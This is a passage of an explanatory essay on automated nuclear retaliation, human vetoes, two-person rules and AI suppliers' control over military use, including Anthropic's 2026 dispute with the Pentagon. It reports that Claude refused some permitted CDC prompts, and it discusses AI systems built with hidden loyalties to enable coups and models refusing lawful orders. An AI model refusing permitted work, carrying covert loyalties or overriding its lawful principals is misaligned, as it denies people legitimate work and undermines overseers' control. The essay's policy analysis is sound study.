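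5. A state with such a machine therefore deters its rival better than a state whose leaders can still choose.

The economist Thomas Schelling developed the general idea in the 1960s. In a game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can win, because only the other driver can then avoid the crash. Schelling also imagined a "little black box" that would start a war automatically under stated conditions. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) quotes his reasoning that the "more automatic it is, the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions".

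A government that would not want to carry out a threat can hand the decision to a person who would, which can serve the same purpose as handing it to a machine. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) analysed games in which each player sends an agent to play and everyone can see the agents' contracts. It found that the right contracts could produce any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player could do better without another doing worse. Visible delegation can therefore support cooperation as well as threats.

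The strategist Herman Kahn described the extreme case in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). His Doomsday Machine was an imaginary device that could destroy all human life. A computer would set it off if sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. Kahn thought it would be a very frightening and persuasive deterrent, but he rejected it because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill too many people. A government wants to make deterrence unlikely to fail and to survive if it does, but the five-step argument covers only the first aim.

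### How certain a threat has to be

Suppose a rival gains G from an attack that goes unanswered and loses L if the victim retaliates, and let q be the chance of retaliation. Attacking is worse than doing nothing when qL is greater than (1 − q)G, or:

q > G / (G + L)

If a rival would lose 99 times as much from retaliation as it would gain from an unanswered attack, any chance of retaliation above 1% is enough to deter it. A rival who expects a 30% chance that a human leader will retaliate already has ample reason not to attack, and raising that chance to 100% would not change its decision. Automation could matter for threats that are much harder to believe, such as a threat to start a nuclear war over a small ally.

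Schelling made a similar point with the "threat that leaves something to chance". If two climbers are roped together, neither can plausibly threaten to jump, but one can put pressure on the other by moving closer to the edge, where either might slip. Britain relies on a different kind of uncertainty. Each prime minister writes secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government, and no rival can know whether the letters order retaliation.

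The argument for automation also combines two different reasons why retaliation might not happen. The people in charge may be dead or cut off, or they may be alive and decide against it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a holder survives in contact with the weapons, and a 60% chance that a surviving holder wants to retaliate. If the weapons themselves survive and work, the default makes a large difference:

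| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance of retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger authority | 0.5 × 0.6 | 30% |
| Veto authority | 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.6) | 80% |
| Automatic retaliation | – | 100% |

In this example, changing the default adds 50 percentage points, and removing the human adds only another 20. A human veto therefore weakens a deterrent much less than a human trigger does, because killing the holder of a veto doesn't prevent retaliation. However, any veto allows extra false responses when the holder can't answer.

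The 60% could be too low, because people retaliate for reasons other than gain. Johnson cites Rose McDermott and colleagues, who think the psychology of revenge explains why leaders would readily order retaliation that looks irrational. Officers may also carry out orders they have rehearsed for years without asking what the retaliation would achieve. Retaliation could still have a military purpose, such as destroying missiles the attacker has held back. But fear tends to make people more cautious, and no leader has faced this decision, so the true figure is unknown.

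### What the rival has to see

A machine can't deter a rival who doesn't know about it, and the rival may need surprisingly good information about it. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) presents a model in which one player moves first and the other sees the move imperfectly. In this model, even slight errors in what the second player sees can remove the advantage of committing first.

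A rival has no good reason to feel sure that a government has switched its launch machine on. If the rival were sure, it would dismiss a faint sign that the machine is off as a spying error. The government could then leave the machine off and avoid the risk of an accident without losing anything, and the rival can work this out too.

Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found a similar problem in many standard games. If observing the first player's commitment slightly reduces the second player's payoff, the commitment is worth no more than one that nobody can see.

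Other results show that a commitment can work even if the opponent can't observe it perfectly. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, describe situations in which delegating helps a player even though the opponent can't observe it. Whether it helps depends on the kind of delegation, whether the players meet repeatedly, and how likely the opponent is to find out. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) show that the first mover's advantage can survive small errors in observing the first move if players may choose their moves partly at random.

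Automation is unusually hard to observe. A satellite can photograph a bunker or a test launch, but it can't show whether the software has a hidden override. A sensible leader would want an override, and the rival would expect that. Inspectors once told two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by measuring neutrons, but according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, AI systems have no equivalent test.

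In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether people find automated threats more believable. In September 2023 they asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. Respondents read a vague warning, then an explicit nuclear threat. In the explicit threat, either Vladimir Putin would make the final decision or an AI system would launch automatically if it detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

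With the explicit threats, the share of respondents who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning rose from 35% to 56%, and support for ignoring it fell from 54% to 45%. When a computer rather than Putin would decide, the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was about 12 percentage points higher, and 20% of respondents strongly opposed ignoring the warning, compared with 11%.

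Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 members of the public, and then with 117 members of the UK Parliament. They removed the sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. They call the evidence for automation across the three studies somewhat inconsistent.

The experiment also gave automation an advantage it might not have in a real crisis, because respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. The threat in the experiment was made to protect an invasion, the situation in which a human leader's threat is hardest to believe, so the results don't show that automation would add anything to a threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on the homeland.

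### What a false launch costs

Suppose a country that keeps humans in control faces a 0.1% annual chance of a deliberate nuclear attack. Automation would halve this to 0.05%, but add a 0.1% annual chance that the system launches in response to a false alarm. The total annual chance of nuclear war would then rise from 0.1% to about 0.15%. If both kinds of war are equally bad, automation is worthwhile only if it prevents more wars than it starts, and it prevents none where the threat of retaliation ordered by humans was already believable enough to deter an attack.

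False launches can also weaken deterrence. A rival holds back because attacking is more dangerous than not attacking, but the gap shrinks if the machine might fire anyway. The rival may then want to disable the machine first. In wargames by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, which Schwartz and Horowitz cite, some groups of experienced players could exploit a cyber weakness in the other side's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of those groups launched a nuclear attack.

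### The Soviet Perimeter system

Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, is the closest any country is known to have come to automatic nuclear retaliation. It entered service in January 1985. By most accounts it was normally off, and a senior official had to switch it on in a crisis.

Valery Yarynich, who helped develop the Soviet Perimeter system, described to *Wired* how it then worked. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors monitored Soviet soil for signs of nuclear explosions. If they detected any, the system checked its links to the General Staff. If the links still worked and no further signs of attack appeared for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, the system shut down, on the assumption that someone in authority was still alive. If the links were dead, it passed launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

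The journalist David Hoffman says that three duty officers in Perimeter's bunker had to decide whether to launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles. If he is right, the officers had trigger authority, so Perimeter could have ordered a strike after the leadership had been killed, but not if the officers were unwilling to launch the rockets.

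Former Soviet officials disagree about how automatic it was:

| Source | Claim |
|---|---|
| Varfolomey Korobushin, Strategic Rocket Forces (1992) | A system that could launch all missiles automatically existed, for use only in a crisis |
| Andrian Danilevich, General Staff (1992) | The Soviets considered automatic launch but rejected it as too dangerous |
| Vitaly Katayev, Central Committee (1993) | The system worked by the early 1980s, but was not completely automatic |
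| Viktor Surikov, missile research institute (1993) | Engineers designed an automatic version, but the military leadership rejected it |

Surikov added that the leadership rejected the automatic version on Korobushin's advice, which makes Korobushin's claim puzzling. The officials may have been describing different designs. More recent accounts, including those of Hoffman and the researcher Pavel Podvig, suggest that a human makes the final decision, but Russia has never published the design.

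Moscow kept Perimeter secret, which is a further reason to doubt that it built the system mainly to remove a rival's doubts about retaliation. The US nuclear specialist Bruce Blair described the system publicly in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Yarynich said it also protected against hasty decisions. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would still be possible if the warning proved true. Used this way, partial automation reduces the pressure to launch on a false alarm, provided the leader trusts the system.

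### The proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), the deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin proposed an American system that would go further. Their main concern was how little time a president would have to respond. A submarine-launched missile already arrives in about 15 minutes, and newer weapons such as hypersonic cruise missiles might leave the president no more than six.

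They considered three other options: forces that could survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on strong intelligence, and weapons placed close enough to put rivals under the same time pressure. Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose from responses the president had approved in advance, and direct US forces to carry one out. They admitted that AI was "no panacea" and that a system can't learn nuclear war through repeated practice, the way software learned the board game Go. They also said their primary concern was not which option the United States chose.

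About five years later, they gave more detail in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. A newly elected president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind the president of that choice during an attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response itself. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on what the sensors showed, and a person would step in if they didn't. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary about the switch.

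These safeguards reduce the risk of a false launch, but they also weaken the commitment. A president who can switch the system to automatic can presumably switch it back. An attacker who uses a decoy to confuse one algorithm could return the decision to a person, which automatic mode was meant to avoid.

Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions, so the satellite error that Petrov faced in 1983 would not have triggered it. The proposed American system would respond to weapons still in flight, which would leave it open to that kind of error. Lowther and McGiffin would, however, keep the current practice of confirming satellite warnings by radar.

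In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) summed up the first article as a plan to give AI control over the launch button. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in September 2019 that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause before using AI. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote, see uses for AI elsewhere in nuclear deterrence but want a "human in the loop" for every decision to use nuclear weapons. Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener objected that the call for an automated system was too vague to assess. The second article partly answers this objection.

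A more basic objection is that the United States keeps nuclear-armed submarines at sea that could retaliate hours or days after an attack, so a president who trusts them doesn't have to decide within six minutes. This doesn't fully answer Lowther and McGiffin, who also worry that an attack could kill the president or cut the links to the forces. But those dangers are reasons to ensure reliable successors and communications, and perhaps to build something like Perimeter, before turning to a machine that launches on warning.

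### Two games between rivals

Even if automation makes everyone less safe, each country may fear being the only one without it. In the first of two simple games, each number shows how good the outcome is for one side, with the state's payoff first and its rival's second:

| | Rival keeps humans | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps humans | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| State automates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

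The state does better by automating whether the rival keeps humans (a payoff of 4 instead of 3) or automates (2 instead of 1). In this prisoner's dilemma, the rival has the same incentives, so both automate and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 from both keeping humans. Restraint can last between patient governments if each side can see the other automate and copy it a year later, because automating first then gains 1 for one year and loses 1 every year afterwards.

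In the second game, the risk of accidents lowers the payoff for automating alone from 4 to 2.5, so a state now does better by keeping humans if its rival does. The game therefore has two stable outcomes: both states keep humans, or both automate. The second is stable because a state that keeps humans against an automated rival still gets only 1.

Whether a state does better by keeping humans in the loop depends on how much it trusts its rival to do the same. If h is the chance that the rival keeps humans in the loop, the state's expected payoff is 1 + 2h from keeping them and 2 + 0.5h from automating. Keeping humans is better only if h is greater than two-thirds. Inspections or believable pledges could raise h. A force that can survive a first strike would reduce the trust needed, because it makes facing an automated rival less dangerous. If it raised the payoff from keeping humans against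 an automated rival from 1 to 1.5, h would only have to be greater than one-half.

The second game favors automation because it counts the risk of accidents only when one side automates alone. If the same loss of 1.5 also applied when both automate, each would get 0.5, and keeping humans would be better whatever the rival did. But leaders may underestimate this risk. Johnson describes an "illusion of control" that makes leaders overconfident about managing a crisis. Two governments that underestimated the risk could behave as if they were in the first game when they were in the second.

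### RAND's wargame and later games

RAND, a US research institute, used a wargame to study deterrence between forces with many autonomous systems and published the findings in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Lead researcher Yuna Wong says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the scenario made China the dominant power in its region, while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. The conflict was conventional, and all sides had AI and autonomous weapons.

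The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, published a move-by-move account of a wargame. Japan and the United States held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched. China's fictional AI adviser then had a single destroyer blockade one Japanese port. The Americans did not understand the purpose of the blockade, and it failed.

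China turned to unrestricted submarine operations, sinking an uncrewed cargo ship and later shooting down uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. "It was a different game after that," Wong recalls. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. The Americans said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if play had continued.

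RAND looked at whether people or machines made the decisions, and which were physically exposed. On the allied side, people made most decisions and machines did much of the fighting. RAND judged that this made escalation less likely and mistakes less damaging. China relied more on machines for decisions but had more people in the field, which RAND considered the most dangerous combination. But the allies' caution, while safer against accidents, also let China decide when to escalate.

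This only weakly supports the view that human control undermines deterrence. The autonomous missile defences were the clearest use of automation as a signal, and they had no obvious effect on China. China may have thought its attacks carried little risk because their targets had no crews, and RAND concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. A rival may therefore care more about whose lives an attack would endanger than about whether a human or a machine decides to respond.

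The game had only one scenario, and the two sides differed in much more than their use of AI, so it can't isolate the effect of human control. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, wargames in general rely on few runs and bias players strongly towards action.

Later games have used more controlled comparisons. In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran crisis games for players with at least ten years of national-security experience. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a randomised trial that varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI. This design directly addresses the problem of observation by separating the effect of a rival's AI from the effect of not knowing about it.

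*Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, gave the same crisis to two versions of a White House committee, one made up of people and one in which GPT-4 played every member. In the crisis, a US destroyer had broken down in the Taiwan Strait and Chinese ships were blocking help. A South China Sea war game at the Hoover Institution, which Breaking Defense reported on, gave both superpowers large fleets of uncrewed craft operated by remote control or AI.

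These games are more about crisis management than the commitment argument. Researchers could test that argument directly by giving some players an automatic response and others a human veto, telling each opponent which it faced, and counting how often opponents attacked in each case. They would also have to include false alarms, since responding to one is the main risk of automation.

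## Several people, governments and companies with a say

Many responses depend on more than one holder. Two people may both have to approve, as in a US missile launch centre, where two officers turn keys too far apart for one person to turn both. Several people may each be able to block a response, or everyone in a chain may have to relay the order. In other cases, one leader may decide alone. Allies and suppliers can also have a say, and each party may want something different.

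### What another approval changes

Suppose each holder approves a response to 10% of false alarms and 90% of real attacks, and always answers in time. If a response needs approval from two holders who judge independently, the chance of responding to a false alarm falls from 10% to 1%, but the chance of failing to respond to a real attack rises from 10% to 19%.

Half of the reduction in false approvals disappears if both holders simply follow the same display half the time, because they act as one person in those cases. False approvals then average 5.5%.

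| Arrangement | False alarms that get a response | Real attacks that get none |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two must approve | 1% | 19% |
| Both must approve, but follow the same display half the time | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| Either of two may start the response | 19% | 1% |
| Any two of three must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Requiring any two of three approvals beats a single holder on both counts, but it takes two more skilled people and probably more time.

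If two people both answer, requiring both to approve a response has the same result as letting either one block it. The results can differ if one of them doesn't answer. If each has an 80% chance of answering in time, requiring both approvals leads to a response to 0.6% of false alarms but only 52% of real attacks. Responding unless one of them blocks it leads to a response to 8% of false alarms and 85% of real attacks.

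Passing an order through a chain of people adds points where it can get lost and does not necessarily add judgement. If five people relay an order and each gets it through 95% of the time, it arrives about 77% of the time. People in the chain usually check whether the order is genuine, but that check cannot show whether the reported attack is real.

### Shared effort and different aims

A colleague can make a holder less careful. Suppose a careful holder approves 10% of false alarms and a careless one approves 50%. Taking care prevents 40 false responses in every 100 false alarms if the holder works alone, but only 4 if the holder has a careful colleague, because the colleague would have stopped most of them. If each leaves the checking to the other, 25% of false alarms get through, compared with 10% for one careful person working alone.

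Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested for this problem in *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000). In a simulated flight task, two-person crews of students were as likely as students working alone to miss events that the computer failed to point out, and to follow its wrong advice. Mosier and colleagues found much the same with professional pilots a year later. These experiments are more relevant to people working at a console than the 1% figure is, since both crew members were watching the same automation.

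Holders may also have different response thresholds. If they see the same evidence, a rule requiring both approvals follows the higher threshold, and a rule that lets either start the response follows the lower one. When both must approve, an operator who would fire at 20% and a colleague who waits for 90% together act as a principal with a 90% threshold would want. But if the colleague has a strong interest in avoiding any response and waits for 99%, the pair will deadlock over some alarms that the principal wanted answered.

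An agreement to fire is stronger evidence that firing is justified when the parties have opposed interests, because someone who wanted to refuse has still approved.

Requiring unanimity can also distort each person's judgement, as Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in a 1998 model of juries. Suppose an alarm is equally likely to be real or false, and two operators with thresholds of 20% each have a separate sensor that is right 90% of the time. If one operator's sensor indicates a false alarm, their answer matters only if the other operator approves, which suggests that the other sensor indicated an attack. The two readings cancel out and leave a 50% chance of a real attack, so the first operator approves. An operator who reasons this way approves everything. If the other still follows their sensor, the pair lets through 10% of false alarms, the same as one person. A principal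 with a threshold of 90% who added the second key to get two independent judgements would therefore get only one.

### The submarine B-59

The best-known story of a colleague preventing a nuclear attack concerns the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October 1962, the day Soviet generals shot down Major Anderson's U-2, US destroyers dropped practice depth charges and hand grenades as signals to B-59, according to US Navy deck logs. The submarine surfaced that evening. Washington had sent Moscow a description of these signals, but Soviet submariners later said they never received it.

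The rest depends on memory. Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-intercept team aboard, gave an account that appeared in a Russian book in 2002. He recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, exhausted and out of contact with Moscow, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo because war might already have begun. Savitsky then talked with Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, and Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer, and decided to surface.

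In a 1997 talk that the National Security Archive later published, Arkhipov placed the danger at a different moment, after the submarine had surfaced. He said American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights and fired bursts nearby, which Savitsky could easily have mistaken for an attack.

No known document from 1962 records an order to prepare the torpedo. The popular version, in which the rules required three officers to agree and Arkhipov alone voted no, goes beyond Orlov's account. Former captains also remembered the rules differently. Some thought they needed an order from Moscow, while Ryurik Ketov, who commanded B-4, recalled a senior officer telling them they could fire if an attack holed the hull.

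If Arkhipov did restrain Savitsky, his advantage was that he equalled the captain in rank and had the crew's respect. He had no better information, since he had heard the same explosions in the same stifling boat. He could also have sailed on another of the brigade's submarines, so the episode is weak evidence for a deliberately designed two-person rule.

### One president with sole authority

The US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone's agreement. Advisers may join the call about the order, but they have no vote. The president proves his or her identity with a code, the Pentagon's command centre turns the order into a coded message, and the crews check that the message is genuine. A two-person rule applies at every stage except the president's decision.

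Defenders of this arrangement point out that a president may have only minutes to decide, and that the arrangement keeps the decision with an elected civilian instead of generals. Critics reply that a first strike is rarely so urgent. In *Foreign Affairs* in 2018, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that the defense secretary should certify that the order was valid, and the attorney general should certify that it was legal, before any first use. Both officials owe their jobs to the president, so they might not be very independent.

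In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a missile launch officer, asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later forced him out, saying that a launch officer did not need to know. Hering had found a gap in the procedure, because a valid code verifies who sent an order but not whether the sender's judgement is sound.

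US military law gives a subordinate only a limited right to refuse. Service members must obey lawful orders, and a court can punish them for carrying out an order that a person of ordinary sense would know was unlawful. The law presumes that an order is lawful, so anyone who refuses risks a judge later disagreeing. A reckless order is not necessarily unlawful. A launch crew receives no evidence or reasons with its coded message, so it could hardly recognise an unlawful order.

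Senior officers would know more. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, said in November 2017 that he would tell a president if an order was illegal and then work out lawful options. One of his predecessors, Robert Kehler, told a Senate committee that month that he would have declined to proceed if he doubted an order's legality. When asked what would happen next, Kehler said he did not know. A president could dismiss an officer who refused and give the order to someone else.

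Restating the rule can lead to government action against the speaker. In May 2026 government lawyers defended Hegseth's action against Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain who had said "you can refuse illegal orders". A Justice Department lawyer argued that Hegseth had inferred an intent to encourage disobedience, according to Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*.

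### Dual control between allies

Allies sometimes share control of a weapon so that neither can use it alone. From 1959 to 1963 Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles. A British officer held the key that launched a missile, and an American officer held the key that armed its warhead. Several European allies host American nuclear bombs under a looser arrangement, in which the United States keeps custody of the bombs and the host country's pilots would drop them. NATO says such a mission would need political approval from its Nuclear Planning Group and authorisation from the US president and the British prime minister.

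Other allies have only a promise. Britain and the United States agreed in the early 1950s that using American bases in Britain in an emergency would be a "joint decision" in light of the circumstances at the time. When American cruise missiles arrived in 1983, Margaret Thatcher's government relied on that understanding and did not insist on a second key. A key lets an ally prevent a launch by doing nothing, but without one the ally has to reach the US government in time and persuade it not to launch.

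Dual control also lets an enemy block retaliation by intimidating either government. If each has a 60% chance of approving retaliation, and they decide independently, the chance that both approve is 36%. France built its own nuclear force partly because it doubted that an American president would risk American cities for European ones.

In conventional operations, allies more often control only their own forces. National representatives in a coalition air headquarters may hold a "red card", which lets them withdraw their country's aircraft from a strike that would break that country's rules. Another country may then fly the same strike, so the card may not protect the people at the target.

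### Replacing the people who might refuse

Hering wanted a check on the human who commands the weapon. A person checking a machine needs information the machine lacks, but stopping a commander takes enough independence to refuse and enough colleagues who will also refuse. An operator who is very good at spotting false radar tracks may still carry out an unlawful order.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that automation could remove this second kind of check. Leaders who wanted to seize power illegally have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the fear that many would refuse has restrained them. If AI systems can do the work of those soldiers and officials, a leader who controls the systems needs far fewer people. The systems could be built to be openly loyal to one leader, a developer could hide loyalties in them, or a small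 group could have sole access to the most capable ones. Davidson and colleagues want governments and developers to build military AI that obeys the law, audit it for hidden loyalties, and keep any small group from controlling too much of it.

History partly supports their premise. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, an elite KGB unit did not carry out a plan to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. After South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, the special-forces commander Kwak Jong-keun testified that the president had ordered him to drag legislators out of parliament and that he had not done it. The president denied giving that order. But when General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing in 1989, the Chinese army replaced him and went ahead with the crackdown.

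If an unlawful order needs 20 people and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, there is an 88% chance that at least one will refuse. If copies of one program replace all 20, the result depends on whoever configured it. But if each person also has an independent 1% chance of wrongly refusing a lawful order, there is an 18% chance that at least one will refuse any given lawful order.

One later response is to build the refusal into the software. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to refuse certain illegal acts even when the person they serve orders those acts. The US company Anthropic included a related idea in the constitution it published for its language model Claude in January 2026. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed,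 and to refuse to help.

This worries people who care about democratic control of the military. Feaver, who described the always/never dilemma, argued in *Armed Servants* (2003) that elected civilians have a right to be wrong, meaning that officers should advise against a foolish policy but carry it out if it is lawful. An officer who blocks such a policy overrules the voters, and if a program blocks it, whoever trained the program overrules them. Refusing a clearly unlawful order is easier to defend, since it enforces rules that legislators made. Orders whose legality is disputed are harder, because a company's engineers would in effect have settled the question months earlier.

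### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can restrict a customer through the contract, refusals trained into the model, or remote access after delivery, or by declining to sell the next version. Remote access can give the supplier real control over an operation. In 2022, for example, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite network, refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet.

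The Pentagon accused Anthropic of wanting this kind of power. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts that both sides accept. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

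On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic that its competitors "would never hold any veto power over" his department, and gave it three days to agree. Amodei replied publicly that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, saying that decisions about how the military fights belonged to the commander-in-chief. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and in early March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk.

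Whether Anthropic had a veto depends on which of its powers is considered. Its usage terms did not give it one in practice. Lin found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. If a commander had broken the terms, the company could not have intervened and might never have found out.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, also said that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later said its leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call in real time to get an exception to a red line. On his account, Anthropic would have had something like trigger authority over those exceptions, because the department would have needed its agreement for each one. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational restriction beyond its usage policies.

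Trained refusals are the strongest of these powers, because they take effect at the moment of use without anyone at the company making a decision. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, but testing may not reveal every refusal. Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* quotes a court filing in which Anthropic says the government gave up its claim of an "operational veto" after deployment and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build in limits beforehand.

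The Pentagon's supporters say a commander can't plan around a tool that may not work because its maker decided it shouldn't. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to the uncertainty when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Voters also can't remove the supplier's chief executive, as they can a president.

The case for Anthropic is that a maker knows its model's failures best and may decline to sell it for work it can't do safely. The Pentagon could have bought a different product. Punishing a supplier for admitting a weakness may also discourage other suppliers from disclosing theirs. Lin noted that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth's formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

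The courts have split, partly because Hegseth made two designations under different laws. On 27 August Lin struck down the designation made under a law that requires a risk of sabotage by an "adversary", and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a law that covers anyone who may "manipulate" how a product works. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic does this whenever it trains Claude to refuse something, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). He had no reason to doubt that the company's motives were noble, but reasoned that they did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement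 of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, though the ruling doesn't bar other agencies from using Claude. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's complaint that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. By 20 November the court had not announced a decision, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's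 Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree to rehear the case.

Also on 20 November, Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reprints his remarks. RedState contradicts him, reporting that Anthropic had allowed weapons development.

Whatever the courts decide, one company's refusal restrains the Pentagon only if its rivals refuse too. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. When any one of several suppliers can provide what a commander wants, the commander is limited only by what the most willing supplier will provide. Similarly, when either of two parties may fire, the one with the lower threshold determines when weapons are fired.

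### The clause on suppliers in NSPM-11

In June 2026, while the lawsuits were under way, Trump signed a policy on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It tells agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. It also forbids anyone to "materially modify" such a system "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

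The sentence leaves unclear whether government approval would also allow a company to keep a way of disabling a system. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) suggests that approval would, because it describes the ban as covering disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval".

The case for the clause is strong where remote access is concerned. If a company had a switch to turn off a weapon in wartime, anyone who hacked or threatened the company could use it too, and a silent update could undo months of testing. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* counts protection against contractors "with their own agendas" among the memorandum's restraints. But a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault can't switch the system off itself. It would have to warn the government and wait, which could take too long if the system was already proposing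 strikes.

The clause is harder to apply to refusals trained into a model. Lin found that Anthropic could not disable or change a deployed model, so a ban on remote interference would have required nothing new of the company. But a model that refuses a task does, in a sense, prevent its own use. If the clause covers such refusals, it could also cover the refusals of unlawful orders that O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build in. The memorandum requires military AI to operate within the law, so the government could approve refusals of unlawful orders, but it would then be deciding which of its own orders the software may refuse.

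## What law and military doctrine require of the human

A contract can limit what a supplier's software does, but the duties of the officer who uses it come from law and military policy. These laws and policies can be compared by whether they require a trigger, a veto or only human "judgment", which step of an engagement they cover, who may waive them, and whether they are binding. Officials often describe them as stricter than they are.

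### The law of armed conflict

The oldest binding rules, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), do not mention AI. They require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Those people must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. No commander can waive these duties. The United States never joined the protocol but accepts that the customary law of war requires feasible precautions.

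The duty to cancel resembles veto authority, and the duty to verify applies when someone assesses the target. Neither requires a person to approve each shot. What is "feasible" depends on the situation, so a crew with one minute before impact may lawfully check much less than a planner with a week. The Pentagon holds that these duties fall on people rather than weapons. A commander may therefore rely on a machine's assessment if that reliance is reasonable, and the law sets no minimum accuracy for the machine.

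### What Directive 3000.09 requires

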